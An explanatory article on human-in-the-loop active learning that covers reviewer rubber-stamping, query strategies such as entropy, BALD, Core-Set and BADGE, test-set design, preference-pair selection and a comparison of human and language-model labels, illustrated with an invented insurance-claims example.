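# Human-in-the-loop active learning: when human review improves AI systems and when it becomes a rubber stamp

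## What people do in the loop: labelling and reviewing

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when people take part in its operation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data as ways of being in the loop. Most of this work is done by labellers and reviewers. A labeller provides answers that become training or test data for a model, and so shapes how the model will treat every later case. A reviewer settles the current case by seeing the system's output, with the power to change it before it takes effect.

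Active learning aims to reduce the time people spend labelling by having the model, or a rule applied to it, choose which unlabelled items they label next. Human review is a safeguard against the errors the model still makes once it is in use. The same people often do both jobs on the same screen, and when they do, a lapse in reviewing can also lead to wrong labels.

### A classifier and its confidence

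A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Developers create it from examples with the right answers (the labels) attached, rather than by writing out rules. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers on those examples come close to the labels. This is called supervised learning, and *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes its aim as finding patterns in labelled examples that allow accurate predictions about new data. If many of the labels are wrong in the same way, the classifier will tend to repeat the mistake.

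Labelling can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that labelling recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and labelling the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, which is nearly seven hours for one minute of audio.

A classifier usually returns a confidence with each answer, which is the probability it assigns to that answer. Confidence is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. If a model were right on 95% of items but reported 99% confidence on all of them, its confidence scores would not help reviewers find the 5% it got wrong.

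The calculations from here on use one invented example. An insurance office receives 10,000 claims a day, and a classifier marks each one "pay" or "refuse". It is wrong on 5% of them, or 500 claims a day, and nobody knows in advance which 500. The office has enough staff to review 1,000 claims a day. If they review a random 1,000, they will see about 50 of the errors. The other 450 or so will go out unreviewed, so which claims the staff review matters as well as how carefully they check them.

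### One turn of the loop

Suppose the office starts with no reliably labelled claims. Clerks carefully decide a few hundred old claims, and the developers train a first classifier on the results. The rest of the archive, which has no reliable decisions, becomes the pool of unlabelled items. A query strategy is a rule that scores the items in the pool and picks which ones to label next. One simple strategy picks the claims on which the model's confidence is lowest. Clerks label that batch, the developers add it to the training set and retrain the model, and the cycle repeats until, as Andersen and Maalej put it, the labelling budget runs out or the accuracy is acceptable.

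Settles illustrates how much it can help to choose which points to label. He generated 400 points in two clusters and trained a classifier to tell the clusters apart. The classifier was right on 70% of the remaining points after training on 30 labelled points picked at random, and on 90% when it selected the 30 points itself from those near its current dividing line. He built this artificial example to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't show how much a real project would save.

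People's work changes once the model is in use, when live claims arrive and somebody is waiting for each answer. In one design that Andersen and Maalej describe, the system passes a case to a person when the model is uncertain, which is called deferral, and lets the other answers stand. In another design, the user sees the prediction and can confirm it or correct it with a button. A reviewer's decision to change the output is called an override.

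Developers can then add corrections and confirmations from live work to the training set and retrain the model every day or whenever enough new labels have built up, which completes one turn of the loop. They retrain because repair prices rise, policies change and new kinds of fraud appear, so a model that learned from last year's claims will fit this year's less well.

### Where active learning came from

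Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out a formal theory in which a learning program puts questions to an "oracle" that knows the answer. To learn which poker hands beat which, for instance, the program submits two hands and receives a yes or a no. Angluin foresaw a difficulty with human experts, because a program learning about tumours might have to invent X-rays to ask about. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang met a similar problem in 1992, when their program composed handwritten characters for people to classify and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. Two 1994 papers avoided the problem by asking only about real items. Cohn and colleagues took these one at a time from a stream, while Lewis and Gale selected them from a pool. Settles's survey gathered this work, and its vocabulary of pools, queries and oracles is still in use.

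### When the reviewer is also the labeller

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" can refer to people with very different jobs, such as an annotator who answers a learning system's queries or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They distinguish roles by asking what would happen without the person. In some cases, no decision takes effect until the person acts, as when a claims clerk must sign every refusal. In others, the system runs by default and the person can stop or redirect it, as when a clerk has an hour to veto refusals. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people in the second role who have the preparation and the means to intervene. Here, "reviewer" covers both clerks, since either can change the output in time.

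In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the loop metaphor. They argue that training with human feedback is a real loop because the person's answer returns to the model, whereas a decision about a claim goes out and does not return. They also hold that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight, and that systems which learn interactively from people are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. The point about design is sound, but the point about deployment is hard to reconcile with the video moderation at Google that Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*. In that system, a model marks stretches of video that may break a policy, and a rater accepts or rejects each mark on the way to a decision about the video. The raters' labels go back into training, so one click can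 be both a review and a label. Rejections are especially useful as clear negative examples.

This is efficient when the rater has looked at the case. If a clerk in the claims office approves a wrong refusal without reading it, the claimant goes unpaid, and the claim enters the database labelled "refuse", as if a person had checked it. A team that approved a random 1,000 claims a day this way would add about 50 wrong labels to the training set daily, all of them the model's own errors.

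*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models the process formally. Each retraining adds some examples labelled by humans and some labelled by the previous model. In that setting, retraining improved accuracy but increased bias. An unchecked approval is in effect a model label recorded as a human one, so developers will believe the data contains more independent judgement than it does. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) raises the same worry about annotators who accept wrong suggestions from a model that then learns from their answers. Mitchell and colleagues extend this worry to AI agents, systems that take many steps on a user's behalf. They argue, but have not measured, that if developers count quick approvals as successes, training may come to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

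Developers can keep the two uses of an answer apart. Deodhar and colleagues tested their improved models on labels that raters had produced without the model's suggestions. In a university statistics course that Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed for three months, eight tutors read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of that feedback before students met a system changed by it, and the tutors' collected comments went into the model only once. (The tutors read the conversations afterwards, so they could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student. Their comments were closer to labels than to review.)

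### Measuring what a reviewer does

Two rates describe a reviewer's work on a set of cases. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who reversed every decision would have a perfect catch rate but also a false override rate of 100%.

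The table applies them to 1,000 random claims from the office, of which the model got 50 wrong and 950 right. There are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong answer corrects it. The figures for the clerk who overrides at random are averages.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Agreement with the model | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
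| Overrides 50 claims at random | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 60% | 2% | 95.1% | 39 |
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |

The clerk who checks with some mistakes catches 30 errors but also spoils 19 right answers, for a net gain of 11 claims. A false override rate of 2% spoils that many because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones.

These rates weight every error equally, but an office may care far more about some errors than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. By that standard, a clerk who caught only the ten largest wrongful refusals might do better than one who caught thirty small ones.

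Augmentation means that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and synergy means that they do better than either alone. Suppose the clerks would decide 90% of claims correctly without the model, and the model alone would get 95% right. If the clerks reach 93% with the model's advice, there is augmentation. A study that compared them only with unaided clerks would report a success, even though the office would have made fewer errors by using the model alone. Synergy would require a result above 95%, such as 96%. Gaube and colleagues treat synergy as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors, because it requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone.

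### What makes a review a rubber stamp

A review is a rubber stamp if removing it would leave almost every outcome the same, even though the system makes errors the reviewer was meant to catch. People usually recognise a rubber stamp by fast clicks and unread files, but defining it by its effect is more useful. Where the model's answer needs a reviewer's approval, removing the review means letting the answer take effect without that approval. The clerk in the first row of the table meets the definition, because all 50 errors in the queue would have gone out without the review too.

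Good reviewers of a nearly perfect system should agree with it almost all the time, so high agreement doesn't show whether they review carefully unless we know independently how often the system is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on one claim in 10,000 and a reviewer checks a random 1,000 claims a day. The reviewer would meet an error about once every ten days. On most days, a careful reviewer would agree with every claim, and so would one who had stopped reading. Their records on those days would be identical, but only the careful reviewer would act when an error came up. Baum and Laux make the same point about a person who watches and rightly does nothing. That person leaves the output unchanged but would have stopped a defective one.

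A reasonable number of overrides doesn't show that review is working, either. In the table, the clerk who makes no mistakes and the clerk who overrides at random both agree with the model 95% of the time, but the random clerk nearly doubles the number of errors.

When a system's accuracy is roughly known, reviewers' agreement rate can be judged against it. Google's moderators accepted 35% of their model's suggestions. The developers had set the model to flag generously, requiring only that at least 40% of its suggestions be right, and Deodhar and colleagues take the closeness of the two figures as a sign that moderators were rejecting false alarms at about the expected rate. The inference is reasonable but weak, since moderators could reject the right proportion of suggestions and still pick the wrong ones. Better evidence comes from a comparison with experienced raters who judged the same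 videos and had no fixed productivity targets. On videos with suggestions, replacing plain graphs of the model's scores with segments that moderators could accept or reject raised the precision of their decisions (the share of the videos they marked as violations that the experienced raters also marked) by a relative 7%. It raised recall (the share of the experienced raters' violations that the moderators found) by a relative 14%.

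## Choosing which items people label

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In the version that used human labels, they started with 30 labelled comments, half of them hostile. In each of ten rounds, a query strategy picked 50 more from a pool of 3,800, which brought the training set to 530. They tested every classifier on comments outside the pool.

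Anyone who runs an active learning loop has to decide how to start it, how to pick items, how many to pick at once, how to retrain, when to stop and what to test on. A poor decision on any of these can waste much of the labellers' time.

### The seed set

The seed set is the group of labelled items used to train the first model. It is usually chosen at random, because there are no confidence scores to rank the pool by until that model exists. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used a seed set of 100 random items. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) used 20 images of handwritten digits, two of each digit.

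A balanced seed gives the first model examples of every class, but it is easier to get in an experiment than in a real project. Hakimi and colleagues already had labels for their whole pool and revealed each one when the loop selected that item. If 22% of the comments in an unlabelled pool were hostile, people would have to label about 70 random comments to find 15 hostile ones.

Rare classes are even harder. Suppose 1 in 200 of the claims office's old claims comes from a staged accident. A random seed of 300 claims has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and a random seed of 100 has a 61% chance. If the clerks know such claims exist, they can add a few by hand from old fraud files.

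### Scoring one item at a time

The simplest query strategies use only the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Here, p₁ is the highest of these probabilities and p₂ is the second highest.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, and the highest score goes to the labellers first.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the smallest margin goes first.
- Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over all the answers, and the highest goes first. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum (1.10 nats for three answers) when all are equally likely.

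With only two answers, such as "pay" and "refuse", the three rules put claims in the same order, starting with the claim whose probabilities are closest to 50%. With a third answer, the rules can order claims differently. Suppose the office adds "pay in part", and the model gives three claims the following probabilities.

| Claim | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
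| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 | **1.09** |
| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Margin picks A, while least confidence and entropy pick B. No rule picks C.

Each score has an advantage. The least-confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is wrong, so if the model is well calibrated, labellers will see the answers most likely to be wrong. Margin favours claims whose top two answers are almost equally likely. On claim A, the third answer is very unlikely, and one label might change the model's answer on every similar claim. Entropy uses all the probabilities, which helps if the office will use them all, for instance to estimate the cost of its open claims.

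Entropy can mislead, however, when there are many classes. If a model gives one answer 80% probability and a hundred others 0.2% each, the entropy is 1.42 nats. That is about twice the entropy of an even split between two answers (0.69 nats), even though the model clearly favors one answer.

### Doubt that a label can settle

A model may give a claim a probability of 50% because it has seen too few claims of that kind, and labeling more of them will help. It may also do so because the policy wording is so vague that competent clerks would split evenly on such claims, so further labels will only confirm the split. Least confidence, margin and entropy give both kinds of claim the same score.

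Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, uses disagreement among several models to choose which items people label. Developers train the models on the same labelled set, but vary the random starting point or the portion of the data each one gets. Every model then votes on every item in the pool, and the items with the most evenly divided votes go to the labellers. A divided vote is useful because it means the labels collected so far are compatible with more than one answer.

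Counting votes, however, ignores how confident each model is. Two models that give a label probabilities of 51% and 49% count as disagreeing just as much as two that give it 99% and 1%. The theory behind the method is also a problem, because it calls for querying every item on which any two plausible models disagree. Ash and colleagues point out that with neural networks this means querying everything, since such flexible models can fit the existing labels and still disagree almost anywhere else.

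Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that does use each model's confidence. They called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

BALD score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two models both give a claim a 0.5 probability of "refuse". The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. Each model's prediction has the same entropy, so the BALD score, which is the difference, is 0. If one model instead says 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy of the average is still 0.693, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.325, so the score is 0.368. Ranking by the entropy of the average would treat the two claims equally. BALD ranks the second one higher because at least one of the models must be badly wrong about it, and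 a label will help to show which. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to choose galaxies for people to classify, calls this pattern "confident disagreement between possible models".

The formula is also fast to compute. Houlsby and colleagues wanted to measure how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that directly means updating the model for every candidate item and every answer it might receive, or 20,000 trial updates for 10,000 claims with two possible answers each. They showed that the BALD score equals the same quantity but needs only the predictions of the current models.

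Training a large committee of neural networks would take a lot of computation, so Kirsch and colleagues approximate one with dropout. They run a single network many times, each time with a different random part switched off, and treat the outputs as predictions from different models. They acknowledge that this adds considerable noise to the scores. BALD can separate disagreement between models from ambiguity in the items only as well as the runs reflect the uncertainty that remains given the labels.

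The distinction matters most where people have good reasons to differ. In the TikTok study, labellers agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.43 on the comments that three people labelled in the main round. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue that high entropy can be inherent in such a task, and that entropy sampling is therefore unsuitable for it. They also object that the usual strategies, including those that aim for a representative sample, don't consider having several people label the same item. One alternative they describe, from Baumler and colleagues (2023), is to predict how much labellers will disagree about each item and query the items where this prediction differs most from the model's entropy. Gruber, Alber and colleagues' argument is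 conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment.

### Batches and near-duplicates

In the textbook version of active learning, people label one item per round. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, say this fails for neural networks because a single label has no measurable effect on accuracy and each round requires a full training run. Kirsch and colleagues add that it makes poor use of experts' time, since a hospital would have to call in a specialist for one scan, wait for the model to retrain and then call in a specialist again. In practice, people therefore label items in batches.

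Filling a batch of 50 with the 50 highest-scoring items can waste labels, because similar items get similar scores. If the model has low confidence on one photograph of a hail-damaged roof, it will probably have low confidence on every other roof from the same storm. Those roofs may fill the batch, even though the model would have needed only the first few labels to classify the rest.

Kirsch and colleagues reproduced the problem by filling the pool with three copies of every digit, made slightly different with random noise. Choosing ten images at a time by BALD score then gave worse results than choosing at random. Even without the copies, BALD's results got substantially worse as the batch size rose from 1 to 40.

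Their own method, BatchBALD, scores a batch by estimating how much all its labels together would reveal about the model. It counts any overlap only once, so a second copy of the same digit adds little. It builds the batch one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the score most. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD reached 90% accuracy after a median of 90 labels, compared with 120 for BALD, but it takes more computation. Ten images with ten possible digits each have ten billion combinations of answers, so the method has to estimate the score from a sample of them.

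Core-Set, Sener and Savarese's method, chooses items spread across the pool, regardless of how uncertain the model is about them. It uses the numbers that the network computes for each item just before its final answer as the item's coordinates. It aims to choose the batch that minimizes the largest distance from any item to its nearest labelled item. An exact solution would take too long, so a greedy procedure repeatedly adds the item whose nearest labelled or already chosen item is farthest away.

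Sener and Savarese prove that this largest distance limits how far the model's average error on the whole dataset can exceed its error on the labelled items. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model fits its labelled items perfectly, which they concede is not entirely realistic. Core-Set can be used before the confidence scores are reliable, and it won't fill a batch with copies while the pool still holds items that are farther away. But it also uses labels on items that the model already gets right, and it depends on the network placing similar items close together. When Ash and colleagues used networks without a built-in structure for images, Core-Set often did worse than random choice on the more complex data.

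Their method, BADGE, combines uncertainty with diversity. For each item, it treats the model's current answer as the true label and computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training on that label would make to the network's last layer. The gradient's squared length is proportional to Σp² + 1 − 2p₁. In the table, this expression is 0.49 for claim A, 0.54 for B and 0.015 for C, so if the claims are otherwise comparable, those with confident answers have short gradients.

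Treating the model's guess as true is cautious because Ash and colleagues prove that no other label would give a shorter gradient. If the correct answer for claim C were one of the two unlikely ones, the gradient's length would be 1.715, more than a hundred times its length under the model's guess.

BADGE then draws the batch at random, one item at a time. An item's chance of being drawn next is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. An exact copy of a chosen item is at distance zero, so it cannot be drawn. Items the model is confident about have short gradients that lie close together, so a batch seldom includes more than one or two of them.

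With BADGE, developers don't have to set the balance between uncertainty and diversity. This is useful because each setting they try selects different items, which people must then label. Ash and colleagues ran 231 experiments with different networks, datasets and batch sizes. They often found that selecting for diversity worked better in early rounds and selecting for uncertainty worked better in later ones. In their example of this pattern, BADGE did about as well as whichever approach was better at the time.

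### Retraining and stopping

After each batch, developers can continue training the existing model or restart from random weights. Continuing is quicker, but Ash et al., Kirsch et al. and Hakimi et al. all restarted. Kirsch et al. found that restarting helped the model improve even when batches were very small. They also note that a network's final performance depends partly on its random starting weights. Restarting each round prevents one unlucky set of weights from influencing the choice of every later batch.

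Teams usually stop labeling when they have spent their budget or when the model reaches a target accuracy. A budget is simple to apply, but it is unrelated to whether the next batch would be worth its cost. A target requires measuring accuracy after every round, and these measurements vary by chance, so a team that stops at the first reading above 95% will sometimes stop before the model's true accuracy reaches 95%.

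Another approach is to compare the accuracy gained from recent batches with the number of labels they took. BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% on the digits and 200 to reach 95%, so the last five points took more labels than reaching 90% did. Whether the extra labels are worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. Accuracy also levels off when the strategy keeps missing a part of the pool that the model gets wrong, so a flat curve isn't always a reason to stop.

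### The test set

Before anyone chooses a seed, the team should set aside a random sample of the cases the model will face as the test set. The team should not use this set for training or for deciding when to stop. It needs a separate random sample, called a validation set, to make that decision.

The items from active learning cannot serve as a test set, because the query strategy picked them for being unusual. Suppose the office's pool holds 10,000 old claims, the model is wrong on 500 of them, and 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence. A test on those 1,000 would show an error rate of 30%, when the true rate is 5%. If the model had already trained on them, the test would probably understate the error rate instead. A random sample of 1,000 claims would give a figure within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20, while a random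 sample of 100 would give one within about 4.3 points.

Good test data can require more labeling than the training data. Hakimi and colleagues set aside 1,200 comments, each labeled by at least three people, which is more than twice the 530 comments in their largest actively chosen training set. They used 15% of the 1,200 to decide when to end each training run and the other 85% for the final scores. They drew the 1,200 comments and the separate pool from a group of 5,000 immigration comments, in which they had raised the share of hostile comments to 40%, according to a language model's labels, from 30% in the larger collection. This gave the classifiers more hostile examples to learn from, but it also means that the scores apply to this altered mix rather than to a random sample of immigration comments.

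### How selection goes wrong

A model trained on 30 comments has unreliable confidence scores because they depend heavily on which 30 comments it got. A strategy that relies on these scores may draw several batches from one small part of the pool. A validation set will show that the scores are unreliable if, for example, only 60% of answers given at 90% confidence are right. The remedy that fits what Ash and colleagues observed is to choose the first few batches at random or for diversity, and to select by uncertainty later.

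Some items are impossible to label, such as a blurred scan or a claim form with half its pages missing. The model's confidence on them tends to be low and they resemble nothing else in the pool, so strategies based on uncertainty and on diversity will both favour them. Core-Set is especially prone to this because its greedy procedure picks the item farthest from the labelled ones. If four claims lie at 0, 1, 2 and 50 on a line and only the one at 0 has a label, the next choice is the one at 50, whatever it contains. The warning signs are a growing share of "cannot tell" answers, more disagreement between labellers and more time per item. The labelling screen has to offer "cannot tell" as an answer, or labellers will guess and their guesses will go into the training set as labels.

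Missing a rare class is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. If the office's seed contains no staged accidents, the model may mark every such claim "pay" at 98% confidence. An uncertainty-based strategy will then never pick one for a clerk to label, and the records will show no errors of that kind. The office can find these claims by labelling some random claims in every round, including those with high confidence. If 1 claim in 200 is a staged accident, the clerks would need to label about 600 random claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For classes the team already knows about, it can spot the gap by keeping a running count of labels per class. Kirsch and colleagues found that BALD had picked too few examples of some classes from a set of 47 letters and digits, even though all were equally common in the pool.

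Even when none of this happens, the labelled set gradually stops resembling the pool. Active learning does this partly on purpose, but it becomes a problem when the labels are also used to estimate how often the model is wrong, for example. Developers can correct for the bias if they know each item's chance of selection. Suppose that, in the same pool of 10,000 claims, the clerks label a random half of the 1,000 low-confidence claims and a random 1% of the other 9,000. They would find about 150 errors among the 500 and 2 among the 90. The raw error rate is 152 out of 590, or 26%. Counting each low-confidence claim twice and each of the others a hundred times gives 300 + 200 = 500 errors in 10,000, which is the correct 5%.

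The correction is fragile, since one more error among the 90 would raise the estimate to 6%. It is also impossible when a strategy always selects the highest-scoring claims, because the other claims have no chance of being labeled.

Weighting doesn't solve every mismatch. Kirsch and colleagues warn that BALD and BatchBALD work poorly when some classes are much more common than others in the test set, because both methods select items for learning all classes well, regardless of how often each occurs. An office where nearly all claims are routine has this imbalance.

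### Choosing pairs of answers for language models

Developers of language models also collect preferences. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns from many such choices, either directly or through a reward model that predicts how good an answer is. The item to select is then a pair of answers. Houlsby and colleagues showed in 2011 that a pair can be treated as a single item with two possible labels, "first is better" and "second is better", so BALD applies with little change.

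Under the commonly assumed Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a quality score r, and people prefer the first of two answers with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Under this model, people pick the better answer 52% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions about which kind of pair to label.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties. They compute a confidence interval for the difference in quality between two answers and query pairs whose interval includes zero. If the interval is entirely above zero, the first answer is almost certainly better, so a label would add little about their order, however wide the interval is. They report that this method needs fewer labels than earlier ones on both real and synthetic preferences.

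Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selected pairs of answers in which one was probably much better than the other. They had 30 language models available to answer each prompt, and chose pairs by estimating the quality of every answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better, on average over four benchmarks, than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Methods designed to find the best answers tended to pair two strong ones, and the resulting models did worse than those trained on random pairs.

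The two results are compatible if the goals differ. Zhao and Jun want to predict the order of every pair correctly, and the near-ties are the pairs whose order is still unknown. Melikidze and colleagues mainly want to improve a model's answers, and a pair with a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one is a less noisy training example. When they trained a reward model instead, the saving was much smaller, since it took 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection. Their labels also came from a language model that scored each answer separately, so the experiment doesn't measure how people judge close pairs.

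Choosing pairs with large predicted differences doesn't always help, either. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) first selected prompts on which the model's answers had high entropy, then took the pairs with the largest predicted difference. This had little or no consistent advantage over random pairs in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Their labels came from automated judges too. Melikidze and colleagues may have got a different result because they could choose answers from 30 models of very different ability, and so find larger differences, whereas Oh and colleagues took both answers in a pair from the model they were training.

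## Checking whether active learning saves labels

Picking items from the pool at random is an alternative to any query strategy and takes almost no work to set up. Active learning saves labels only if people would have to label more randomly chosen items to get an equally good model. The savings range from hardly any labels in some projects to many in others.

### A fair comparison

Researchers usually compare learning curves. They train one model on items picked by the active learning strategy and another on random items, test both after every batch, and plot each model's score against the number of labels. The vertical gap between the curves is the difference in score at the same number of labels, and the horizontal gap is the number of labels saved at the same score. The area under a curve, divided by the range of label counts, gives the average score over the whole run.

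Researchers need to give both models the same seed set, training settings and test set, and repeat the comparison from many random starting points. Suppose a model's score typically varies by 0.02 from one start to another. The difference between two averages of ten runs will then typically vary by about 0.009 through chance, so a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that one model is better.

Learning curves leave out the time it takes to set up and run the loop. Someone has to install the selection software, connect it to the labelling screen and choose a strategy, and the labellers may have to wait while the model retrains. Suppose the claims office's clerks take ten minutes to decide an old claim, and active learning would save them 1,000 labels. That is about 167 hours of work, so the office saves time even if a developer spends 80 hours building the loop. If each label took 30 seconds, active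 learning would save only about eight hours of labelling, and random selection would take less time overall.

Most published comparisons are simulations like the TikTok experiment, in which the researchers already have all the labels. A team with an unlabelled pool can't do this, because plotting the random curve would mean labelling the examples it hopes to skip. But it can run a smaller check. The office could label 300 chosen claims and 300 random ones, train a model on each set and compare the two models on its test set. If the model trained on the chosen claims does no better, the office can drop active learning. Either way, it can add the random claims to the training set.

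### Four strategies against random choice

The TikTok experiment comes close to this standard. Hakimi and colleagues compared entropy, BALD, Core-Set and BADGE with random choice on four encoders, small pretrained language models that developers can turn into classifiers. They ran each combination from ten random starts, and did so separately with labels from crowd workers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

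That makes 12 comparisons with random choice for each strategy. The table shows in how many of these the strategy's average area under the curve was higher, equal or lower.

| Strategy | Higher than random | Equal | Lower than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| BADGE | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| BALD | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Core-Set | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no strategy reliably beat random sampling. BALD and Core-Set, if anything, did worse than random sampling, but entropy did a little better than the conclusion suggests. With 530 human labels, classifiers trained on the comments entropy selected scored higher than those trained on random comments on all four encoders, by 0.002 to 0.026. On three of the encoders, that was roughly a third to a half of what a team would gain by labelling all 3,800 comments in the pool. The gain is modest, and the team would not have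 known beforehand to pick entropy.

These scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for hostile comments with the F1 for the rest. Hostile comments therefore count for half the score, although they make up only about a fifth of all comments.

The experiment's design limited how much the strategies could help. Hakimi and colleagues had already used a language model to reduce 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and they drew the labelled pool from those. Selecting 500 comments from 3,800 also means taking more than one in eight, so a strategy can't be very selective. The researchers tested one task in one language, and they point out that labellers in a live loop might shift their standards from round to round, which a simulation can't capture.

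Researchers had similar doubts before the current language models appeared. Hakimi and colleagues cite Lowell and colleagues (2019) among the studies that found the gains unreliable. They also cite Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) among those in which active learning strategies failed to beat random selection, often because of the examples in the pool.

### Labels from a language model

If a language model can label the whole pool for a few dollars, a team may not need to choose which items to label. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28 at late-2025 prices. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on the 24,774 comments outside the test set. The table gives the classifiers' macro-F1 against human labels for each encoder.

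| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | **0.740** | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | **0.771** | **0.759** | **0.752** |

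Classifiers trained on the large GPT-5.2 label set outperformed those trained on human labels on three of the four encoders. On two of those three, the advantage came entirely from having more labels, since 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels did no better than 3,800 human ones. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels for the full pool performed about as well as those trained on human labels.

The human labels may have been at a disadvantage. Only one person labelled each training comment, and the six crowd workers had different standards. In the main round, the strictest called 37% of comments hostile and the most lenient 16%. The test labels were majority votes, which even out such differences.

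The price gap also overstates what a whole project would save. Hakimi and colleagues divided the $416 they spent on human labelling evenly among 5,000 comments, but each test comment needed three to six judgements and each training comment needed only one. If all 8,150 judgements cost the same, the training labels cost about $194 and the test labels about $222. A team that trains on GPT-5.2's labels still needs people to label the test set, so it would spend about $250 instead of $416, a saving of 40% rather than the 90% or so you would infer from the table.

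The wording of the question mattered for both people and models. In a pilot, ten crowd workers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and hardly agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.175, where 0 means chance-level agreement, as it does for Krippendorff's alpha. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two. The labeller first says whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration, then whether it portrays those groups negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes.

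GPT-5.2 received the same two questions and the same guidelines. When it was asked the single question instead, it labelled 30% of the comments hostile, compared with 22% when the question was split. It tended to treat any angry remark that mentioned immigration as hostility towards immigrants, even when the target was a politician. With 3,800 labels, the single question lowered macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050, so the classifiers scored below those trained on human labels on every encoder. With the full 24,774 labels, most of this difference disappeared, and even classifiers trained on the single-question labels beat those trained on human labels on three encoders.

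The classifiers trained on language-model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels had over 90% confidence in 2–14% of their errors, depending on the encoder. The range was 11–30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for Qwen3.5's. If the claims office's 500 daily errors followed the same pattern, clerks who reviewed only the claims below 90% confidence would miss 10 to 70 errors a day from a model trained on human labels, and 105 to 195 from one trained on Qwen3.5's.

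Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the source of the labels. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the classifiers trained on language-model labels also had more than six times as much training data. Training both sets of classifiers on 3,800 labels would separate the effect of the label source from the effect of the amount of data.

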